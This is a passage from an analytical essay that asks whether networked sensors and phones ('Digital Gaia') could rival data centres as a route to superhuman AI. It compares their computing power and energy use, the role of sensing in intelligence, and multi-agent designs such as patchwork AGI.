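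The compression method from Covenant-72B would cut the small sensor's 44-day transmission to about seven hours, and DiLoCo would let the sensor transmit only occasionally. But the sensor would still need 2.4 gigabytes just to store the model's parameters at 32 bits each, and enough power for a very large number of calculations. Tiny sensors therefore can't train a general model together, even if their radios improve.

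They can share small models and sensor readings. A river gauge could send a neighbour a 1,000-parameter model of its own stretch in about six seconds. A million sensors transmitting constantly at 5 kilobits per second would produce 5 gigabits per second in total, which is no more than the fastest link between Google's four regions could carry. Those readings could all go to a data centre to help train a model.

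## Where the computing power and the energy are

A river gauge can't hold a large model, but the world has billions of small devices, and most of them sit idle for most of the day. If their combined computing power rivalled that of the data centres, Digital Gaia would at least have the hardware for a superhuman mind. Whether it does depends almost entirely on phones, because thermostats, meters and light bulbs add very little.

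### From microcontrollers to graphics chips

*How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (Hilbert and López, 2012) adds up the world's computing power between 1986 and 2007. It counts general-purpose computers, such as PCs, servers, games consoles and phones, separately from chips that do one fixed job inside another machine. General-purpose computers provided 41 per cent of the total computing power in 1986 and 3 per cent in 2007.

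Graphics chips, which draw the picture on a screen, supplied most of the other 97 per cent, so this is less promising for Digital Gaia than it sounds. Microcontrollers, the small processors in things like cars and microwave ovens, are much closer to what Vinge had in mind, but they had held the majority only until the mid-1990s. AI researchers later found that graphics chips were very good at training models, and many of the chips in today's data centres descend from them.

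The total for 2007 was about 196 billion billion instructions per second. In an earlier paper, quoted by Mother Jones (2011), Hilbert and López put the general-purpose part "in the same ballpark" as the maximum number of nerve impulses in one human brain, 10^17 per second. The comparison is rough, because the general-purpose part, three per cent of the total, is about 60 times that number, and an instruction isn't equivalent to a nerve impulse.

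### Phones against AI chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures capacity in H100-equivalents, meaning a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second relative to those of Nvidia's H100. An operation is one addition or multiplication, and 8 bits is a fairly coarse precision that AI companies now use widely, especially for inference. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion such operations per second. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI chips at 15.7 million H100-equivalents. If one instruction counts as one 8-bit operation, all the computers in the 2007 inventory combined would equal about 100,000 H100s.

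*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2025) mainly studies larger machines but also tests an iPhone 16 Pro, whose AI processor can perform 35 trillion operations per second. The paper doesn't state the precision of those operations. If it is 8 bits, 57 of these phones would match one H100, and about 890 million would match the whole stock of AI chips.

Most phones are slower than that. If people use 4 billion smartphones (a round and probably cautious figure) and the average one performs 10 trillion operations per second (a guess), their combined capacity would equal about 20 million H100s, slightly more than that of the AI chips of December 2025. But Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the AI chips would have overtaken the phones within about three months and would have twice their capacity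 by the end of 2026.

On paper, the phones use about as much energy per operation as an H100, roughly 0.35 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The iPhone's main chip draws at most about 12 watts, so 57 of them would draw about 680 watts, while Epoch AI lists the H100 at 700. A data centre also draws about as much power again for its servers, network and cooling. The phones wouldn't need a new power station or grid connection.

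### Battery, heat and memory

A phone battery holds about 14 watt-hours, enough for about 70 minutes at 12 watts, so the phones would have to work while charging, mostly at night. Phones also have no fans, so they slow down when they get hot. The table applies rough discounts to the 20 million.

| Limit | Assumption | H100-equivalents left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 billion phones at 10 trillion operations per second | 20 million |
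| Battery | Phones work only for 8 hours a day, while charging | 6.7 million |
| Heat | They run at half their peak speed | 3.4 million |
| Willingness | One owner in 100 takes part | 34,000 |

Data centres don't reach their peak speed either. Epoch AI assumes that they get about 30 per cent of it during training, which would reduce the 15.7 million to 4.7 million. Phones would lose some of their speed for similar reasons, but the two totals would still be fairly close if every owner took part. The phones' total depends far more on how many owners are willing to take part than on batteries or heat.

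Memory speed is a more complicated limit. Phones have plenty of it in total. The iPhone 16 Pro can read 60 gigabytes per second from memory, so 4 billion phones with half that speed could together read 120 million terabytes per second. Epoch AI estimates a total of 68 to 75 million terabytes per second for all the AI chips that the five largest designers have shipped.

But a phone does much less computation each time it reads a model from memory. The processor has to read all of a language model's active parameters to produce each token. A model with 4 billion parameters takes up about 2 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so the iPhone can produce at most 30 tokens a second. Each token needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion. At 30 tokens a second, that is 240 billion operations per second, less than 1 per cent of what the processor can do.

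A data centre reads the parameters once and uses them for many people's questions at once, a practice called batching. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested this with an 8-billion-parameter model on Nvidia's B200 chip. The chip used 6,449 joules per answer when it handled one question at a time, and 548 when it handled 64 together. A phone usually has only one user. It could take batches of questions from strangers, but it would need memory to keep track of them, and the iPhone has only 8 gigabytes.

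In the phone test, the 4-billion-parameter model took about 37 seconds per question at 4-bit precision and got 38 per cent right. At 16 bits it got 42.5 per cent right but took 92 seconds. An Apple desktop with an M4 Max chip ran the 4-bit version in 3.5 seconds and got 44.5 per cent right. However, the phone used less energy, about 350 joules per answer compared with 840 for the desktop. At that rate, a full phone battery would last for about 140 answers.

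Phones are therefore better suited to non-urgent work that can be split into separate pieces, such as overnight practice attempts for reinforcement learning, than to long chains of reasoning.

### What owners have actually pooled

Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, is the largest project so far to run on computers lent by volunteers. Epoch AI puts its peak at 2.43 billion billion operations per second, more than the world's top 500 supercomputers combined at the time. Only about 1,200 Nvidia H100 chips, at their 8-bit rating, would match that figure.

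That comparison understates the volunteers' computing power, because protein simulations mostly use 32-bit numbers. An H100 performs about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, so for this kind of work the volunteers' machines matched about 36,000 H100s. That is still only about 0.2 per cent of the AI chips in the world at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that 100 days at Folding@home's peak would provide enough computation to train a model like GPT-4, if the volunteers' machines could exchange updates quickly enough.

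Owners contribute much more computing power for money, as they do in the Bitcoin network, than Folding@home gets from unpaid volunteers. Bitcoin machines compete to find numbers that meet a certain condition, and the winning machines' owners receive new bitcoins. Epoch AI valued the network's equipment and sites at about $30 billion by multiplying its speed, 943 billion billion guesses per second, by one mining company's costs per unit of speed. That much money would buy roughly one gigawatt-scale AI data centre.

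The same mining company assumed that its machines used 15 joules per trillion guesses. If every machine in the network were that efficient, the network would draw about 14 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that the AI chips alone, without the rest of their data centres, would draw over 10 gigawatts. So independent owners have been willing to run equipment that uses electricity on the same scale as the AI industry's. The machines can't run AI models, though, because their chips calculate only one function.

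Bitcoin is also a poor precedent for small devices. People first mined it on home computers, until specialised chips in large sites with cheap electricity made that unprofitable. A network that paid for AI work would probably shift to large sites too. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, an iPhone 16 Pro working for eight hours at half speed would in theory do about 14 cents' worth of computing, and less if the work didn't suit it. That would have to cover a cent or two of electricity and faster battery wear. The owner of a rack of data-centre chips would have much more reason to join.

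Networks for AI training are still small. The largest that Epoch AI found at the end of 2025 was Templar, which trained Covenant-72B. It ran at 0.9 billion billion useful operations per second, about 1/300 of what a leading AI data centre could provide. Using Folding@home and Bitcoin as guides, Epoch AI thought such networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. Reaching the upper figure would require about as much money as Bitcoin attracted.

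### Sensors that collect their own power

Counts of connected objects other than phones and computers usually come to around 20 billion. If each has a microcontroller that performs 100 million operations per second, their combined computing power would equal that of about 1,000 H100s. Some, such as cars and cameras, have much faster chips. But even if the average were a hundred times higher, the total would equal about 100,000 H100s, fewer than the equivalent number in a single large data centre.

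The objects that Vinge imagined might have to run on light, heat or vibration instead of batteries. A sensor that collects 100 microwatts and uses one picojoule per operation can perform 100 million operations per second. About 20 million of these sensors would match one H100 at 8 bits, or about 10 million at 16 bits, where an H100 runs at half the speed. Matching all the AI chips of December 2025 would take about 310 trillion sensors, or nearly 40,000 for every person on Earth.

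Both inputs are somewhat optimistic. Indoors, a small solar cell may need several square centimetres to collect 100 microwatts. A chip designed to run neural networks can achieve one picojoule per operation, since the H100 uses less than that, but an ordinary microcontroller typically needs at least ten. The smallest devices can do far less computing. In December 2025, groups at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan described light-powered robots, smaller than a grain of salt, that sense temperature and move without outside control. They run on about 75 nanowatts. Even at one picojoule per operation, which is more efficient than their actual processors, it would take about 26 billion of these robots to equal an H100.

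This leaves out communication, which takes far more energy than arithmetic. A radio that draws 10 milliwatts while sending a megabit per second uses 10,000 picojoules per bit, as much energy as 10,000 operations. Suppose a sensor in the hills above the river basin listens for chainsaws. Sending all the sound it records, at 256 kilobits per second, would take about 2.6 milliwatts, or 26 times its power supply. But it can perform over 6,000 operations on each of the 16,000 sound samples it takes per second, which is probably enough to recognise a chainsaw on the spot, and then send a message of a few bytes.

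Small objects can't match a data centre at reasoning, but they can discard irrelevant data using little energy. This seems to be the best energy argument for putting computing power into them.

### How far data centres can grow

The data centre's main advantage is how fast its computing power grows. People replace their phones every few years, but the number of phones changes slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. It also reports that the capacity chip companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

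Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, which rents most of its chips, was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, with a power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts. On paper, about 100 million iPhone 16 Pros would match OpenAI's computing power, if their owners lent them and kept them plugged in.

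A shortage of electricity could stop the growth of AI data centres. In mid-2026, the largest known AI data centre was the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI estimated its size at about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts, and its cost at $35 billion. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has since overtaken it.

Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months. Most of the difference presumably comes from more efficient chips, which give companies over 40 per cent more computing from the same power each year. If the power trend continued from 1.1 gigawatts, one site would reach 10 gigawatts in early 2029. Few places could supply that much, but companies could spread the load over linked sites, as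 in Epoch AI's 23-site design.

Data centres are already struggling to meet demand. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises a commentary in which two Epoch AI researchers estimate that the number of tokens the world could produce is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. They say the comparison is difficult, but if their estimates are even roughly right, AI companies have a strong reason to move some of the computing onto their customers' devices.

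### How good small models have become

*Intelligence per Watt* mainly investigates how much work could move to local machines. Saad-Falcon and colleagues collected more than a million questions: half a million real prompts from ChatGPT users, half a million reasoning problems, and about 38,000 exam questions. They gave these to more than 20 models small enough to run locally (using at most 20 billion parameters per token). For the ChatGPT prompts, another AI model judged whether the small model's answer was at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. The other questions had reference answers.

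The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, succeeded 71.3 per cent of the time. The paper's headline figure of 88.7 per cent assumes that a user chooses the best of all the models for every question, but nobody knows in advance which model will be right. It also gives credit for lucky guesses. If 20 models guessed independently on an exam question with ten options, at least one would be right 88 per cent of the time. The 71.3 per cent figure is therefore a better guide to what small models can do.

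Saad-Falcon and colleagues then divided accuracy by the power the chip drew, and called the result intelligence per watt. It rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, as the best local model's success rate went from 23.2 to 71.3 per cent and the power fell from roughly 290 watts to 170. This measure does not include time, so a machine that takes an hour to answer scores as well as one that takes a second, if both draw the same power. Accuracy per joule, which does include time, rose 18-fold.

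The gain may be somewhat exaggerated, because the paper lists its 2023 model as Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1. That name normally refers to the version not trained to follow instructions, which would do badly on chat. "Local" also covers a wide range of machines. The 2025 result comes from an M4 Max with 128 gigabytes of memory, 16 times as much as the iPhone has.

Data centres are still more efficient at running the same models. When each chip handles one question at a time, a B200 gets about 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as the M4 Max and 1.6 to 2.3 times as much per joule. With 64 questions at once, the B200 gets about 28 times as much accuracy per joule on the 8-billion-parameter model. If cooling and other equipment doubled the B200's energy use, it would still get about 14 times as much.

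The paper nevertheless finds that local machines could save a lot of energy. In a simulated day of 80 million questions, a program sent easy ones to small models on M4 Max machines and the rest to Qwen3-235B on data-centre chips. When the program chose correctly 80 per cent of the time, the system used 64 per cent less energy than it would have used by sending every question to the large model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues explain that most of the saving comes from using smaller models. A data centre could run those models too, in batches, and would probably save even more.

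Better small models therefore make phones and laptops more useful for everyday questions and also let a data centre answer more questions with the same chips. About 19 per cent of the questions in the simulation were too hard for any of the four small models, and even a perfect program would have sent those to the data centre.

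## Whether superhuman intelligence needs sensors everywhere

Small devices can't match a data centre's computing power, but they are in direct contact with the world. If intelligence depends on that contact, Digital Gaia might have an advantage that a data centre couldn't make up for with more chips.

### The world as its own best model

Rodney Brooks built small mobile robots at MIT in the 1980s, when most AI programs reasoned with symbols that stood for things such as boxes and bananas, using facts supplied by programmers. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) proposed that an intelligent system should get all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals as physical action. Such a system would need little internal description of its surroundings, because "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so the system has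 to sense it appropriately and often enough. This is very close to Vinge's later idea of using the physical world as a database.

One of the robots, Herbert, wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. The parts of its program that produced its behaviour did not send each other messages. One part turned the robot until it faced a can. Another started moving the arm when it detected that the wheels had stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could hand Herbert a can.

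A later robot, Toto, made maps. Each time it recognised a new landmark, a small process began to represent that place and connected to the processes for neighbouring places. Together these processes formed a map the robot could use to find its way, although no central part of the program stored it.

These robots suggest that networked objects can coordinate by observing the effects of one another's actions, which uses no radio power, and can build a shared map without a server. They also needed very little computing. Two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, avoided obstacles and chased moving objects using a single chip with 256 logic gates.

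But Brooks's argument doesn't require sensors *everywhere*. Herbert had to sense the desk in front of it well, but readings from another continent would have been useless to it. The thinking also doesn't have to happen where the sensors are. Brooks's first robot, Allen, carried its own sonar, but its program ran on a separate computer. Brooks also listed problems he had not solved, including how to make more than about a dozen behaviours work together and how to combine information from several sensors when a task requires it. Digital Gaia would face both problems with billions of devices.

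Brooks also argued from evolution. Life took billions of years to produce animals that could move around and react well, while writing is only about 5,000 years old. He concluded that reasoning and language are fairly simple once the ability to move and react is in place. AI has since developed in nearly the opposite order, with language models that write essays and software without having a body. Brooks's supporters could fairly reply that these models learned from text written by people with bodies, but if such second-hand contact with the world is enough, a data centre can have it too.

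### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) accept that models can learn a great deal from text, but say that AI developers have used or will soon use most of the human data that can still improve a strong model. They expect further progress to come mainly from experience, meaning data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment.

One argument against relying on imitation is that it also copies mistakes. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got past each stage by forming hypotheses, running experiments and observing the results. An agent that can't do this might never get beyond what people already believe.

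Silver and Sutton also want an agent's rewards to come from the environment. In a common training method, a person reads a health assistant's advice and judges whether it is good, so the assistant can't learn strategies whose value the person doesn't recognise. If it learned from users' heart rates, sleep and activity instead, it could discover useful advice that no expert would have approved.

This argument supports Digital Gaia better than Brooks's does. Networked objects could provide long streams of observations, ways to act and measurements of the results. Silver and Sutton also mention an argument that improving even one such measurement very effectively might produce broad intelligence, because a simple goal in a complex environment can demand many different skills. For example, a network whose only goal was to prevent floods might eventually have to learn about forestry and how to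 persuade people. This is a possible mechanism for the step Digital Gaia lacks, from coordination to general intelligence.

But it would need an enormous number of trials. AlphaProof, a mathematics program from Google DeepMind, started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proof system. A river basin that flooded ten times a year would take ten million years to produce a hundred million floods. Engineers could simulate the floods instead, but a data centre would run those simulations much better than a network of river gauges.

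AlphaProof also shows that experience, in this sense, doesn't require sensors, because its environment was another program. Even for the physical world, Silver and Sutton imagine agents that could use digital interfaces to monitor environmental sensors, operate a telescope remotely or control a robotic arm in a laboratory. Genewein and colleagues similarly suggest that data from agents' own interactions, in simulations and in the real world, could make up for a shortage of good training data, and an agent in a data centre could interact in all of these ways.

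The system would have to act as well as observe. An agent with a billion thermometers has plenty of data, but it gains experience of its own only if it can change something and see how the readings respond. Current methods may not be good enough to make use of such experience. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, Sutton says most existing algorithms still can't learn continually, and he expects superintelligent agents to take several decades.

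### Mathematics without sensors

Mathematics is a good test of how much intelligence depends on sensors, because proving a theorem requires no sensor data. In September 2026, OpenAI released a model that did extremely well on one set of hard mathematical problems and solved two that mathematicians had been unable to solve.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's benchmark of exceptionally difficult problems with known answers. Some of the problems would take a specialist several days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a corrected version with 43 problems, two of them public, so the score would correspond to 40 of the 41 private ones. Epoch AI's own tests let a model run Python code and use up to a million tokens per problem. OpenAI ran the test itself, possibly with different settings, and reported the best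 result at any level of effort.

OpenAI also funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, so the score, though impressive, isn't fully independent evidence. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems in the original Tier 4 set, along with their solutions.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents another test, made up of 68 problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. All of them were unsolved in August 2026, so no one had access to the answers. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with 72 hours of working time and $300 of computing. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none.

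The models worked in conditions very unlike Digital Gaia. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that the models had no network access or human guidance, but they did have programming tools and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, none later than 2022.

Epoch AI then made less systematic attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the problems at a total cost of over $220,000, though its benchmark score remains 3 per cent. Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so the budget was probably one reason for the low score.

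The need to use Lean may also have lowered the score. When an earlier OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem, its proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions from one source or another. Many of them came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs.

An AI system can produce new mathematics without sensors. The models still depended on papers by people, who have senses, but not on any new observations. This counts strongly against the idea that advanced thinking requires constant contact with the physical world.

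It doesn't show that a system without sensors could be superintelligent, because Bostrom's definition covers virtually all domains. Mathematics is unusual because a proof checker gives quick and almost perfectly reliable feedback. Silver and Sutton point out that a new drug still needs trials in the real world. A superintelligence would need new observations whenever an answer depended on something nobody had recorded.

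### How a weather forecast is made

Weather forecasting constantly needs new observations of this kind because readings soon go out of date. Weather stations, ships, buoys and aircraft report local conditions. Balloons carry instruments through the atmosphere, usually twice a day. Satellites provide most of the data, mainly by measuring radiation, from which computers can infer temperature and humidity.

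A forecasting centre turns these readings into a forecast in roughly three steps:

1. The computer starts with its previous forecast for the present moment and works out what each instrument should be reading if that forecast were right.
2. It compares these predictions with the actual readings and corrects its picture of the atmosphere. This is called data assimilation.
3. A model divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the laws of physics to calculate how conditions will change, a few minutes at a time.

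Suppose the previous forecast gives 14 degrees for a town and the local station reports 16. If the forecast is typically wrong by 1 degree and the station by half a degree, the usual formula weights each by one over the square of its error. The station then counts four times as much as the forecast, and the new estimate is 15.6 degrees. The computer also adjusts its estimates for nearby places that have no station.

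Brooks's principle works only for part of this process. The world is the best source for today's weather, but forecasting next Tuesday's requires a model of how the atmosphere changes, however many sensors there are.

Weather forecasting needs dispersed sensors, but the computing is easier to do in one place. The weather in a town five days from now depends on air that is thousands of kilometres away today, so the town's own station would need readings from much of the hemisphere to make the forecast itself. Sending the readings to a few centres is much simpler. A centre that received a billion 100-byte readings a day would need an average bandwidth of less than 10 megabits per second.

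AI has greatly reduced the computing needed for weather forecasts. In *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (2025), Anna Allen, Stratis Markou and colleagues describe Aardvark Weather, which replaces all three steps of conventional forecasting with a single machine-learning system. It takes observations from stations, ships, balloons and satellites, and produces a global forecast and local forecasts for individual stations. It used about a tenth as much observational data as conventional systems, but its global forecasts were more accurate than those of the main US system for several variables and forecast lengths. Its local forecasts were useful up to ten days ahead.

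Aardvark makes forecasts without a physics model, but its training relied on a historical record of the atmosphere that scientists had produced with one. So it didn't learn how weather works from raw observations alone. It can produce a forecast in about a second on four data-centre chips, so a small organisation could run it almost anywhere, though it would still need observations from around the world.

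Road traffic is a much simpler example of the same arrangement. Saffo described a live map of San Diego's freeways that California's transport department put on the web in 1995. Sensors in the asphalt measured the speed and density of traffic and sent their data to a single workstation.

### Where the computing has to be local

Some devices can't send their readings away and wait for instructions. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a driver on Earth couldn't steer a rover around a rock in real time. In *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (2023), Vandi Verma and colleagues report that NASA's Perseverance rover travelled 17.7 kilometres in its first Martian year. Its onboard navigation system assessed the route for 88 per cent of that distance.

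Distance is a weaker reason for local processing on Earth. Most of Brooks's robots updated their behaviour every 0.04 seconds, and a signal can travel 500 kilometres through fibre and back in about 0.005 seconds. A car's brakes, like the flaps on the fighter's wing, need their own processor mainly because a connection can fail. At motorway speed, a car covers around 60 metres during a two-second outage.

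Other instruments produce too much data to send. At CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, bunches of protons cross inside the CMS detector about 40 million times a second. A full record of each crossing is roughly a megabyte, so recording them all would produce about 320 terabits per second, more than a major transatlantic cable can carry. Electronics close to the detector have about four microseconds to select which crossings to keep. They pass on around 100,000 a second, or one in 400, and discard the rest.

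Owners may also refuse to share their data, as hospitals often do to protect patients' privacy. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (2022), Sarthak Pati and colleagues trained a model to outline brain tumours using scans from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. Each site kept its scans and sent out only the changes to its copy of the model, much as in DiLoCo. Compared with a model trained on public data, the resulting model was 33 per cent better at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons would target.

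That improvement came from having a larger and more varied set of data, not from keeping the data in separate places. If the hospitals had pooled their scans, a single data centre could probably have done at least as well. Local training was valuable because the hospitals would not otherwise have taken part.

### What a data centre could get by subscribing

A data centre doesn't need its own sensors if its operator can buy readings from sensors that others own. Adding more sensors would then help the data-centre route as much as Digital Gaia, and perhaps more, since a data centre could do more with the readings. So even if intelligence needs contact with the world, that need gives Digital Gaia little advantage over data centres.

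These examples make a modest case for local processing. The rover avoids rocks, the detector discards most of its data, and the hospitals' computers help to train one specialised model. None of these jobs requires the local devices to have general intelligence, and a data centre could do the more demanding computation in each case.

Permission to control equipment is harder to get than sensor data. A water company might sell its river-level data to anyone but refuse to let an outside AI open its reservoir gates. Without that permission, the AI could predict floods but could not learn from its own attempts to prevent them. Digital Gaia has an advantage here if owners trust their own devices to act but don't trust a distant company. If they also trust the company, the data centre can use the same sensors and effectors.

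Filtering may be the best reason to make the objects themselves more intelligent. The microphone that listens for chainsaws in the hills will discard the sound of a landslide. The data centre can't correct this mistake, because it never receives the recording. To avoid it, the microphone would need to recognise that a sound was unusual and might matter, even if it wasn't programmed to detect that sound.

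## Whether many limited machines add up to a superhuman one

A microphone that recognises unusual sounds is still a very limited machine. Digital Gaia relies on combining a great many such machines. Since 2019, AI researchers have developed a more detailed version of this idea, in which AI programs pass work to one another.

### General ability without a general machine

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thought most writers on superintelligence were wrong to picture a single agent with its own goals. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) points out that people develop AI systems to perform tasks, such as translating a document, and that research and development also consists of tasks. Once AI systems can do most research and development tasks, they can produce a new system for almost any job someone wants done. Drexler called the result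 Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS.

In this model, no single program has to be generally intelligent. If someone needs a program that predicts landslides from sound, and none exists, a set of development services can find the data, train a model and test it. The collection is general because it can develop the services it lacks. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides for a January 2019 workshop, Drexler shortened this to a slogan, roughly that "comprehensive" can take the place of "general". He also thought that the self-improvement Good had expected of one machine could happen across the collection, with some services improving the tools that build others and no program needing to rewrite itself.

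AI has developed only partly in this way. Drexler expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but companies trained general language models that can translate, write code and answer medical questions, and then adapted them for particular jobs. This weakens the case for assembling general ability from narrow parts, because a single model already has a lot of that ability.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, started from what those models still lacked. A model might reason at PhD level about a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. Under their patchwork AGI hypothesis, general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents that make up for one another's weaknesses, although none is generally intelligent alone. They describe several ways in which the agents could do this:

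- Routing sends each task to the agent with the best skills or tools for it.
- Decomposition splits up a task that no single agent can do. To produce a financial report, one agent might ask a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends in code. The first agent would then combine the results.
- Specialisation gives agents different strengths. Developers often adapt an agent to one field with special instructions and procedures, which can make it worse at other things.
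- In a market, agents sell their skills to one another, so nobody has to plan the whole job.

All of these depend on shared protocols, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, which help agents find and use tools and communicate with one another.

Tomašev and colleagues also give an economic reason to expect such a network. The best models are too expensive for most jobs, so customers will often choose cheaper ones that are good enough, and developers will produce many specialists. The network might become general gradually, or quite suddenly if someone introduced a much better program for dividing and assigning work. If the network hired human experts for narrow jobs but set all the objectives itself, Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

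A patchwork AGI would only be about as capable as a person. Genewein and colleagues consider the next step, in which every member is already an AGI. Large numbers of these AGIs might form a "group agent", such as a fully automated corporation, or trade in a market that solves problems no member understands. Dividing the work better could also help the agents improve one another. But it's hard to predict what abilities would emerge, because researchers understand little about how this happens in complex systems.

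These proposals don't specify where the hardware would be. Today's AI agents mostly run in data centres, often as copies of the same few models. They could also cooperate while running in different countries or on phones, but a river gauge can't run a capable language model. The modern ensemble idea is therefore mainly about combining limited minds, and offers much less support for a superhuman network of valves and thermostats.

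### A hundred voters and one shared mistake

In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about majority decisions that is one of the oldest mathematical arguments for large numbers. Suppose voters choose between two answers, each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. With three voters, the chance that all three are right is 21.6 per cent and the chance that exactly two are right is 43.2 per cent, so the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time. This rises to about 75 per cent with 11 voters and about 98 per cent with 101, which makes the larger group more reliable than an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time.

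If the voters are worse than chance, having more of them hurts accuracy as much as it would otherwise help. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority vote of 101 voters is right about 2 per cent of the time.

The voters' mistakes also have to be independent. Suppose 101 river gauges vote on whether the town will flood tonight, and all use the same estimate of how much water runs off wet fields. If that estimate leads to the wrong answer in 40 per cent of storms, every gauge will be wrong in the same storms. The majority will then be right 60 per cent of the time, no more often than a single gauge.

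Even a weak correlation between voters' mistakes makes their majority much less accurate. Suppose the correlation between any two voters is 0.1, where 0 means that their mistakes are unrelated and 1 means that they always make the same ones. The standard formula for the equivalent number of independent voters is n / (1 + 0.1 × (n − 1)), where n is the actual number, so 101 voters are equivalent to only about nine independent ones. Their majority is right roughly 73 per cent of the time instead of 98. A million voters with the same correlation would be equivalent to only ten.

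If a model's training data has a gap, such as a missing chemical interaction, a copy that checks the model's work will probably have the same gap. This is a problem for a data centre full of copies. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) therefore argues for teams of AI agents that think differently. Developers can make copies vary by adding randomness to their outputs, or by asking one to reason as an economist and another as a political theorist. Models with different training data or designs should differ more deeply, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes.

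The two philosophers also rely on a 2004 result by Lu Hong and Scott Page about searching for solutions. Someone who improves an answer step by step may get stuck when no change they can think of makes it better. A person with a different method might continue from there. Suppose each of three methods gets stuck on 30 per cent of problems, independently of the others. All three will get stuck on the same problem only 2.7 per cent of the time, while three copies of one method will still get stuck 30 per cent of the time.

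Hong and Page proved that, under certain conditions, a diverse group does better than a group of the best individual problem solvers. One condition is that, for any answer short of the best, someone can find an improvement. This condition comes close to assuming that diversity will work, and the mathematician Abigail Thompson has criticised the theorem as trivial.

The history of science gives better reasons to value diversity. Singer and Garzino Demo give the example of stomach ulcers. An influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause, and most researchers settled on excess acid. A few kept investigating bacteria, and in 1984 two of them published evidence that the majority had been wrong. Thousands of identical researchers in a data centre might all have dropped the bacterial explanation at once.

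### Work that cannot all happen at once

Using more machines can also speed up work, but only up to a point. The computer designer Gene Amdahl explained why in 1967. Suppose a job takes one machine 100 hours, and other machines can share 90 of those hours equally. Ten machines need 10 hours for the part they can't share and 9 for the rest, or 19 in total. A hundred machines need 10.9 hours, and no number of machines could finish in less than 10. A single machine that worked 20 times as fast would finish in 5.

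Amdahl's law doesn't include the time spent on coordination. If every extra machine adds six minutes to the job, about 30 machines finish it fastest, in 16 hours. A hundred machines take about 21 hours, and a thousand take about 110, which is longer than one machine would take.

Software managers know this problem from Fred Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), which warned that adding people to a late project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports something similar for teams of AI agents that build applications. The number of tokens used per agent fell as teams grew to about eight members, then rose. These figures measure only token use, so a larger team might still have produced better software.

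Amdahl's limit applies to how much faster extra processors can finish a fixed job. In 1988, the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people with more processors tend to take on larger jobs instead. A million microphones can listen to a million hillsides, though they can't recognise one chainsaw a million times as fast as one microphone can. Taking on larger jobs is probably the best use of the many devices in Digital Gaia.

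### Teams of agents compared with one

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested when a team of AI agents does better than a single agent. They compared one agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents worked separately, and a program put their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an agent called an orchestrator divided the task, gave instructions and checked the results.
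- In a decentralised team, all the agents debated with one another to reach agreement.
- A hybrid team had an orchestrator, but its members could also exchange some messages directly.

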